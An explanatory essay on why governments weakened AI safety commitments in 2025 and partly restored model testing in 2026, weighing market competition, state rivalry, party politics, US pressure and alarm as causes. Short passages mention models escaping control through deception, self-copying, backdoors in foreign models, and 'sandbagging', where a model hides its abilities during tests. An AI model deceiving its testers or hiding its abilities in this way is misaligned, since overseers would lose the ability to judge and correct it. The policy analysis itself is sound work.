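# Why governments changed their AI safety commitments: market competition and politics as explanations

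## What governments promised on AI safety, and what became of it

In 2023 and 2024 many governments promised to test the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and to limit the harm they could do. In 2025 several of them weakened, renamed or dropped their promises. In 2026 the United States brought back part of its testing, mostly on a voluntary basis. Observers disagree about why governments retreated in 2025 and what the partial return in 2026 means.

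A safety commitment is a government's stated or legal undertaking to find, limit or prepare for harm from AI. It can be a declaration, an order, a law or a public body with staff and a budget. Some of these are much harder to undo than others.

### Some terms

Most of the commitments concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Because that level keeps rising, officials who need a fixed threshold have mostly based it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but developers can estimate it in advance, and using it doesn't require agreement on how capable the model is.

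An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it must be based on powers the president already has under the Constitution or a statute, and a later president can revoke it by issuing another.

The AI summits are a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes the series as improvised, with no formal structure and a heavy reliance on each host country.

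### The promises of 2023

The first promises came from companies. On 21 July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among them a promise to make sure products are safe before release, as the law firm Slaughter and May reported in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*. The G7 group of rich democracies drew heavily on these commitments for its own code of conduct, according to Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025).

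On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders issued the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, together with the *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. The central action of the code's eleven is testing by both outsiders and the developer's own staff, at several points in a model's life and above all before release. The G7 wanted developers to check whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hack, interfere with critical infrastructure, copy themselves or train other models. Developers should also check for harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy, report publicly on each significant new release, and guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft. The governments themselves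 promised little more than to develop proposals for monitoring whether organisations kept to the code. They offered it as interim guidance until there were more lasting rules.

On the same day President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Here there was a legal duty. It fell on companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", which Biden defined as a broadly trained, general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. He gave three examples of such tasks:

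- making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- escaping human control through deception.

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring these companies to report regularly on their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected both the training and the weights. The companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people act as attackers and try to make a model behave harmfully, and what they had done about the findings.

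Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

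Biden's order based its reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The rules required companies to give the government information, but the government could not use them to approve or block a model. The rest of the order was much broader, covering workers, consumers, privacy, equity and civil rights, so the same document addressed both biological weapons and discrimination in hiring.

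On 1 November, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident, and that nobody fully understood what those models could do. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies in proportion to them, support a research network and meet again in 2024, but allowed that national approaches might differ. The declaration contains no budget, no penalties and no deadline for any national policy, so it is hard to break in any strict sense.

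The next day, ten countries and the EU, this time without China, went a little further. In *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement which the UK government published, they and leading AI companies recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together on testing.

The institutes date from the same week. Britain's opened on 2 November, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It grew out of a taskforce for which ministers had announced £100 million earlier in the year, according to Kraus. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: testing advanced models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and academics. Testing was to cover misuse, social harms such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control.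 Ministers said the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any model safe, and would have no responsibility for release decisions.

Biden's order led directly to the American institute. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, to support the department's new duties under the order. NIST later reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that these agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for publishing the results.

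### Europe's law and the Seoul pledges

The European Union wrote its commitment into law with the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Companies must also keep technical documentation, except for some open-source models.

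Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of training, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers of these models must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by adversarial attack), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

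At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the main promise again came from companies, with governments as brokers. The UK government announced sixteen initial signatories, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, copy in the AGORA policy database), each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company could not stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. On paper, this goes further than anything governments had promised to do themselves, but the companies set their own thresholds, with input from their governments "as appropriate".

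Compliance has been partial. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with a published policy, ten of them original signatories. The other six original signatories, including Mistral, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, are not on the list.

Governments made two promises of their own at Seoul. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping to build biological and chemical weapons. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the ten countries and the EU that had backed the Bletchley statement on testing affirmed the importance of coordinating their research. Later that year the U.S. Department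 of Commerce announced an international network of safety institutes, with a first meeting in November, the month Donald Trump won the U.S. presidential election.

### From January 2025 to December 2026

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, which ended the order's reporting requirement. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

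In February the Paris meeting, now called the AI Action Summit, focused on investment and economic opportunity, and Kraus records that the United States and Britain both declined to sign its closing statement. Soon afterwards Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On 3 June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which MeriTalk covered in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

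In the first half of 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for damage done by AI. In November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which are separate from the rules for general-purpose models. Several American states had passed their own AI laws, and in December Trump issued an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), aimed at preempting state laws, or overriding them by federal authority.

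The direction then partly changed when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after a postponement. The order asks developers to give the government 30 days of access to certain new models before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier outline had 90 days, and the final text rules out any licensing requirement, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

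As of December 2026, the American arrangement is voluntary and mainly concerns hacking. The National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists criticises this concentration of authority in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The White House finished the testing framework in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had still not published the framework more than a month later, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

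The American institute was renamed for a second time after Trump ordered federal agencies in September to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre still helps build tests, and in October Scale AI released 600 chemistry questions developed with it to measure how much a model helps users with knowledge that could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In Europe, the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and the Commission has had the power to impose fines since August.

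### The question

There are five main explanations for why governments promised so much on AI safety in 2023, took back much of it in 2025, and then, in the United States, restored some of it.

One explanation for the changes is market competition. AI companies compete for customers, capital, staff and a technical lead, and governments loosened their safety commitments to avoid holding back their own companies. Another is state rivalry, in which leaders came to see safety rules as a handicap in a contest with China. A third is party politics, since the coalition that took power in Washington in 2025 associated "AI safety" with its opponents' programme. Governments outside the United States also face pressure from other governments, above all Washington, which objects to foreign rules on American technology companies. The last explanation is alarm about the models themselves. Governments move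 towards testing when a new system looks dangerous and relax when the fear fades.

Market competition and politics can work together as explanations. Kraus, writing in August 2025, put the Trump administration's influence first but also cited geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success.

Which cause mattered most affects what anyone could do about the retreat. If an election caused it, another election can reverse it. If competition caused it, new leaders would face the same incentives, because whoever takes more care alone risks falling behind. The remedy would have to include an agreement among the competitors, whether companies or states. If pressure from Washington caused it, other countries' policies would depend on American politics, whereas a government protecting its own company would have reason to keep its policy whoever was in the White House.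 And if alarm brought testing back in 2026, the testing may last only as long as the alarm does, unless somebody writes it into law first.

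## What counts as a weaker safety commitment

People who write about the retreat tend to group very different events together. Kraus, for instance, counts a summit statement that left out a word, two institutes that changed their names, a draft law that the European Commission withdrew, and a pledge by companies to protect elections that expired without a replacement. Something different got weaker in each case, and the explanation for one may have little to do with the others.

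### Five measures

A government's safety commitment can be stronger or weaker in at least five ways:

- Wording is how ministers and official documents describe the danger and the aim. A plan to legislate belongs here until a legislature passes it.
- Legal force is whether anyone breaks a law by ignoring the commitment.
- Resources are the money, technical staff and access to models that officials have to work with. Access is worth most before release, when a developer can still fix a model or hold it back.
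- The range of harms may be misuse alone, or it may also include social harms such as bias, and loss of human control over AI systems.
- Delivery is whether officials and companies do what they undertook to do.

A commitment's wording, legal force and funding can move in opposite directions, and they did not match from the start. The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm but imposed no legal duty. Biden's order bound companies, but the American institute that grew out of it had only about $10 million a year.

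The measures also depend on one another. Without legal force, a testing body keeps its access only as long as companies allow it, however large its budget.

### The G7 statement of 2025

On 17 June 2025, G7 leaders published a statement on AI for prosperity (G7, 2025). As Kraus pointed out, the word "safety" never appears in it. "Safe" appears once, in the title of an action plan from the year before. The G7's 2023 code centred on testing for dangers, but in 2025 the leaders wrote mainly about getting public services, small businesses and poorer countries to use AI. The harms they mentioned included strain on energy grids, threats to jobs in the arts and the exclusion of developing countries.

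Counting words alone is a poor test, because a government can write "secure" and mean much of what it used to mean by "safe". The leaders still wanted "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI". But they wrote nothing about severe misuse or loss of control in any terms, which supports the word count in this case.

The G7 didn't withdraw the Hiroshima code of conduct either. In an annex, it promised to raise awareness of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's framework for companies to report on how they follow the code. The G7's commitment therefore became much weaker in wording and covered a narrower range of harms. It couldn't lose legal force because the code had always been voluntary. Delivery still depended on whether companies kept reporting.

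### The British institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers gave it a new team to study criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its founding paper of 2023 had listed bias among the things to test, so Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, was not quite right when he said in the 2025 announcement that the institute's work wouldn't change.

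Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that other programmes in the department would deal with bias. He added that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that this should not be ignored. So loss of control stayed within the institute's work, although the press release hadn't mentioned it.

The institute kept up its testing of models. *Our First Year*, published in November 2024 by its director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, reported evaluations of 16 models and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute. The AI minister told Parliament that the total had passed 30 by October 2025 (Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

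Because these totals are cumulative, they suggest a steady pace of about 15 models a year, not a sharp rise. But the tests became more ambitious. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's next director (Beaumont, 2025), describes a new benchmark for early signs that a model can copy itself, and experiments in detecting "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

Money is harder to compare. The taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million in 2023. The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Ministers then set aside £240 million in the research settlement for 2026/27 to 2029/30, according to the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. That averages £60 million a year, a small cut from £66 million even before inflation. The government announced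 another £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If all of it falls within the same four years, the average rises to £90 million a year.

The institute's access to models also improved. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), reported agreements with the major frontier developers. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

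Britain gave up a plan to legislate. Kyle had said that Labour would put the voluntary codes for frontier AI on a statutory footing, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung still expected the institute to get a basis in law, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether the institute would receive statutory powers. Clark (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI where people use it, and offered no such powers.

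The question of whether to require testing by law came up again in 2026. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over models for testing (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)). Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). By October ministers were exploring changes to a cybersecurity bill to cover loss of control (the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

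The new name got the attention in 2025, but the missing law probably matters more, since a company can still turn the institute away.

### The American institute

In June 2025, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and described the new center as industry's main point of contact in the government. Its staff would continue to sign voluntary agreements with developers and would test models for what he called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

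The centre was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick's list of tasks includes neither bias nor loss of human control.

*Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reported that guidance, testing and evaluation would all continue. According to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, the institute's budget was $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the total at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from another federal fund. It estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, spending the entire $15 million on staff would pay for about 43 people, well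 under half of the British institute's technical staff.

The centre's parent agency asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) lists the purposes as faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors. In March, NIST (2026) had described the centre's focus in similar terms, listing adoption first. More money for an institute isn't necessarily more money for safety, so anyone who scores resources should also check what they are for.

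The centre's agreements with companies continued after its name changed. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, as covering "AI safety research". *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that they were not legally binding. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its existing ones to fit the administration's priorities. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, uses "national security" where the earlier one used "safety", and reports more than 40 completed evaluations. A month later, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited a newspaper report that the White House had reined in the centre.

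Between 2024 and mid-2025, the American commitment became weaker in wording and covered a narrower range of harms. It also lost legal force when Trump revoked Biden's order. Funding hardly changed, and the number of company agreements later grew.

### Scoring one institute

The British institute is easier to score because officials have published more about it. A score of 0 means absent or nearly so, 1 means partial, and 2 means about as strong as one could expect for a body of this kind.

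| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Legal force | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resources | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Range of harms | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Delivery | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 10 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Total out of 12, with wording counted twice | 9 | 7 | 9 |

Wording scores 2 when officials describe the aim as safety, including protection from systems that escape human control, as Ilott and Leung did in 2024. The score drops to 1 for 2025 because ministers presented the institute as a defence against hostile states and criminals, although Kyle's letter was broader. In 2026 officials again referred to safety, alongside security. DSIT wrote of "AI safety and security research", Britain and Germany used both words for a joint statement that the AI Security Institute published in June, and the Cabinet Office named loss of control as a risk.

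Legal force is 0 throughout because no law has ever required a company to give the institute a model. Resources rise from 1 to 2 because the institute was still building up its staff and access in 2024. DSIT lists the growth to over 100 technical staff and the agreements with major developers among its results for 2025–26. The range of harms falls to 1 because the institute no longer covers bias. The criminal misuse team does not widen the range, since it adds depth on misuse, which the institute already covered. Delivery is 2 each year because the institute has steadily tested leading models.

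With equal weights, the institute's score fell by one point out of ten in 2025 and recovered in 2026, which is hardly a retreat. If wording counts double, the score falls from 75% of the maximum to 58% before recovering, which looks much more serious. If wording doesn't count, the total is five in every year. In 2025 the gain in resources exactly cancels the narrower range of harms, so all the change in the total comes from what ministers said.

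Some of these scores are debatable. Someone who thinks the institute was already fully equipped in 2024 would give it 2 for resources that year. The totals would then be 8, 6 and 7, which show a clearer fall and only a partial recovery. Adding one point under legal force for the 2024 plan to legislate would have the same effect.

Adding up the scores also assumes that a bigger budget can make up for a dropped subject, and people harmed by a biased system have no reason to accept that. In the table, 2024 and 2026 both total seven, but the institute in 2026 is better equipped and covers fewer subjects.

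### Was there a retreat at all?

Sceptics can make a decent case that headlines exaggerated how much governments weakened their commitments. They can argue that 2023 was an unusual peak of concern, that most of the promises made then were voluntary, and that the technical work continued under new names.

In Britain, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described the American change as the continuation of the institute's core mission, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025), at the Harvard Kennedy School, disagreed. He saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness, and argued that the language governments use to describe their institutions is never neutral.

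Whether AI safety commitments peaked and then declined depends on what one counts. The G7 Research Group, which tracks leaders' promises at G7 summits, found 24 commitments on AI in 2018, of which 21 dealt with risks. It found two in total from 2019 to 2022, then six in 2023, 25 in 2024 and 47 in 2025. The number of promises was therefore highest in 2025, the year of the supposed retreat, but by then their subject had shifted away from risk.

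The 2023 figure also understates what the leaders did that year, because they issued the Hiroshima code in October, months after their summit. The near-silence from 2019 to 2022 supports the sceptics, in that governments had paid little attention to AI's risks just before 2023. But the 21 commitments of 2018 show that concern about AI's risks was not new in 2023, though the earlier concern was about different risks. A third of the 2018 commitments promoted gender equality.

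Even if 2023 was a peak, safety commitments may still have weakened since then. Governments presented the institutes as lasting bodies and as a response to models that would keep improving. A commitment that stays the same while the models improve covers less of the danger each year. For example, IFP estimates that the American centre would need at least $84 million a year, more than five times what it had, to do all the work on preparing for advanced AI that the Trump administration's own plan assigns it.

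Most promises were voluntary, but when a commitment consists only of words, a government that changes the words changes the commitment. Companies and foreign governments that relied on it have nothing else to go by.

The sceptics' case is strongest on technical work, because there was no general retreat from testing. British testing continued at about the same pace with more staff, and American testing continued on a small budget. The British institute did end its work on bias, despite what Kyle said about priorities. Overall, both countries weakened their wording and covered a narrower range of harms, the American commitments lost legal force, and Britain no longer planned a law.

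### How the choice of measure favours some causes

Ministers can change their wording in a day, while a law usually takes years to pass. Someone who measures speeches and statements will therefore find a sharp break in the first half of 2025, in Paris, Munich and at the G7, within months of a new president taking office in Washington. The timing makes the US election, or American pressure on other governments, look like the cause.

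The pattern is different if we measure safety commitments by laws. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement on his first day in office, which fits an explanation based on party politics very well. But Britain had no binding rules for frontier models before 2025 and has none now, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The main question is then why so few governments ever legislated. The American election in November 2024 can't explain this, because the laws were already missing. Pressures that were present all along, such as competition between companies or between states, are better candidates.

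Someone who counts tests, staff and money finds growth in Britain and, from 2026, new agreements in the United States. They will be inclined to look for the cause in the models' capabilities.

Leaders choose their words for an audience, so a speech at a summit full of investors may overstate how much their policies have changed. Laws tend to understate change because they reflect what the people who passed them intended at the time. European governments agreed on the AI Act by 2024, so the start of its duties in August 2025 is poor evidence of what those governments wanted by then.

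## What it takes to show that something drove a policy change

Most people who write about the retreat list possible causes. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, mentions changes of government, more urgent priorities and "an increased sense of competitiveness around AI progress". These are all plausible, but the list doesn't rank them, and the competitiveness could be between companies or between countries. Saying that one cause drove a policy also implies a claim about what would have happened without it, and that requires more evidence.

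### Four things people call a cause

Trump's repeal of Executive Order 14110 had causes of several kinds, and people often confuse them.

A factor drove a policy change if the policy would have been different without it. The Republican victory in November 2024 is the obvious candidate, since Trump had campaigned on cancelling Biden's executive order on AI. If Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, had won, the order would probably have stayed in force.

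An enabling condition makes a change possible or easy without giving anyone a reason to make it. Biden had acted by executive order, so Trump could undo it without Congress. The repeal depended on this in a sense, but the order was just as easy to revoke in 2024, when nobody revoked it. This condition therefore can't explain the repeal by itself.

A trigger determines when something happens. The trigger for the repeal was the inauguration on 20 January 2025. If the inauguration had been a month later, the repeal would still have happened, but a month later.

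An after-the-fact justification is a reason that someone gives for a decision already made. On 27 January, a week after the repeal, American technology shares fell sharply because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed Trump was "right to rescind the Biden EO", which he said had held back American companies without asking whether China would do the same (Quartz). He added, "Obviously not" (Fox Business, *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*). But China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*.

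A justification can't have driven a decision that came before it, even if it was sincere, as Sacks's may have been. It can still drive later decisions. An analyst quoted by Meyer expected DeepSeek's success to push Washington into spending more on American AI.

Sacks used a similar argument in July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. This time he objected to bans on new data centres and to proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that he had championed the same remedy for years. If someone recommends the same thing after every shock, the latest shock probably didn't prompt the recommendation. It could have come from a long-standing fear of China or dislike of regulation.

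### Where to put rivalry between states

Rivalry between states could be classed as either market competition or politics, the two explanations people often set against each other. It is a kind of competition, and governments in a race may cut corners for the same reason companies do. It is also political, because elected leaders decide how seriously to take the rival and may exaggerate the threat to win votes.

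Suppose an investigator had good evidence that Trump would have kept Biden's order if he hadn't feared China, and that lobbying by companies made no difference. Whether competition or politics drove the repeal would then depend only on whether rivalry between states counts as competition or as politics.

The people involved also mix the two. In the summer of 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter who sits on Meta's board, worried that America would hamstring itself with onerous regulations "while China lights up on this", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025). His complaint is about both costs to companies and national rivalry. There is a similar mixture in the White House's fact sheet on Trump's new AI order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). Officials wrote that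 Biden's rules would stifle the private sector and threaten American technological leadership, that AI must be free of "engineered social agendas", and that Trump was keeping a promise. Someone could quote the same page as evidence of market competition, state rivalry or party politics.

It is therefore better to treat state rivalry as an explanation of its own. It sometimes conflicts with companies' interests. Just before leaving office, Biden proposed limits on exports of AI chips to more than 100 countries, to stop China from getting them indirectly. A government worried mainly about China has reason to keep such limits even though chipmakers have reason to oppose them.

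### What each explanation predicts

The five explanations lead to different expectations about who changes course, when, and on which rules.

| Explanation | Timing | Which countries move | Which parties move | Which rules go | What would reverse the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market competition | When competition between companies intensifies, with or without an election | Those that have leading AI companies or hope to attract them | Governing parties of any kind | Rules that cost developers money or delay releases | Rules that bind all the competitors |
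| State rivalry | When a rival state seems to be catching up | The United States and China first, then countries that want their own AI industry | All major parties | Rules that slow domestic developers, but not export controls | An agreement with the rival, or a secure lead |
| Party politics | Soon after a change of government | Only those where power changes hands | Mainly one party, while the other defends the rules | Rules that voters associate with the other party | Another election |
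| Pressure from Washington | After American threats, or during trade talks | Those that depend most on American trade or protection | Governing parties of any kind | Rules that fall on American companies | A change of policy in Washington, or less dependence on it |
| Alarm about models | Looser when fear fades, stricter after a frightening model or incident | Those whose officials see the evidence or whose citizens suffer the harm | All major parties | Rules against dangers that now seem remote | A new scare |

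These are tendencies, and a clever defender can stretch any of the explanations to fit a case that seems to count against it. Evidence is most useful where two rows differ.

The rules that survived January 2025 are one such case. Two days after the repeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the AI Safety Institute still existed and Trump had not taken a position on the chip export limits. He had also left in place Biden's week-old order aimed at speeding up the building of data centres. According to Michigan Public's *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (2025), Trump told reporters that he would like federal land opened up for data centres.

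The survival of Biden's data-centre order counts against the crudest version of the party explanation, that Trump simply undid whatever Biden had done. Trump himself didn't seem familiar with the order, but his staff probably didn't miss it just because it was recent, since the list of repeals they prepared included a Biden order from 16 January. Its survival fits both market competition and state rivalry, because cheap land for data centres helps American companies and may also help the country stay ahead of China. It also fits a subtler party explanation, in which Republicans objected only to particular parts of Biden's AI policy.

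Sometimes the stated reason and the timing support different explanations. In February 2025 the European Union backed away from its proposed AI liability rules, days after Vice President JD Vance had criticised "onerous" regulation at the Paris summit. The timing suggests American pressure. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy chief, said the aim was to cut red tape and boost competition, not to give in to Vance. That may be true, but her denial is weak evidence because an official who had given in to Vance would probably say the same thing.

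### Following a decision through its records

Political scientists use a systematic form of this reasoning called process tracing. An investigator follows a single decision through drafts, letters, speeches, minutes and interviews, and asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given explanation were true and if it were false. The four standard tests differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

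In a straw-in-the-wind test, the evidence leans one way but isn't conclusive. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale, came to Washington for the inauguration and praised the new administration. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that when asked about Biden's order, he called it too long and strongly agreed with some parts, but declined to say what in it was harmful. If the burden on companies had driven the repeal, a friendly chief executive should have been able to name a burden. But Wang may have been careful about what he said to a reporter.

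An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing does little to confirm it. If party politics drove the repeal, Republicans must have opposed the order before they took office. They did, but people can oppose an order for many reasons. If a Chinese model drove the repeal, the people who made the decision must have known about the model beforehand. An explanation that clearly fails a hoop test is wrong or at least needs major revision.

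A smoking-gun test, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation if it is passed but barely weakens it if it is failed. Suppose a historian found a memo in which Trump's transition team recommended the repeal because of a new Chinese model. The memo would be strong evidence that the model caused the repeal. Not finding such a memo would be weak evidence against that explanation, because transition teams rarely publish their memos.

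The fourth is the doubly decisive test, which confirms one explanation and rules out all the others. A complete and honest record of the transition team's discussions might pass it. Single pieces of evidence this strong are rare, so investigators usually have to combine weaker ones.

Researchers also look for side effects of a proposed cause. If Trump repealed Biden's AI order as part of a general reversal of Biden's policies, he should have reversed Biden on other subjects at the same time, and he did. He revoked the AI order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), where it is 59th in a list of 78 Biden actions. In the opening section he complained about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and mentioned neither AI nor China. This favours the party-politics explanation only modestly, because different advisers may have added items to the list for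 different reasons.

### The order of events from July 2024 to January 2025

The simplest hoop test is that a cause must come before its effect. To apply it to DeepSeek-R1, we need to know when Republicans decided to repeal Biden's order and when the model was released.

Trump began signalling that he would drop the order soon after Biden signed it in October 2023, according to Fortune (2024). At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that December, he promised to cancel it "on day one". The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reports that he presented this as a defence of free speech against censorship by AI. The main events after that were:

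- On 8 July 2024, party leaders voted for a platform in which the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal the order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Convention delegates adopted the platform on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*.
- On 5 November, Trump won the election. Nine days later The Washington Times (2024) wrote that he had been promising the repeal for nearly a year.
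- Later in November, DeepSeek launched a preview of R1, according to Verdict.
- In December, DeepSeek released a different model, which it said had cost only $5.6 million to train.
- On 20 January 2025, Trump took office and revoked the order within hours. On the same day, DeepSeek (2025) announced the full release of R1.
- On 23 January, Trump signed a second order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), telling officials to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that conflicted with American "dominance" in AI.
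- On 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value, according to Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025). Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call, and Sacks wrote his defence of the repeal.

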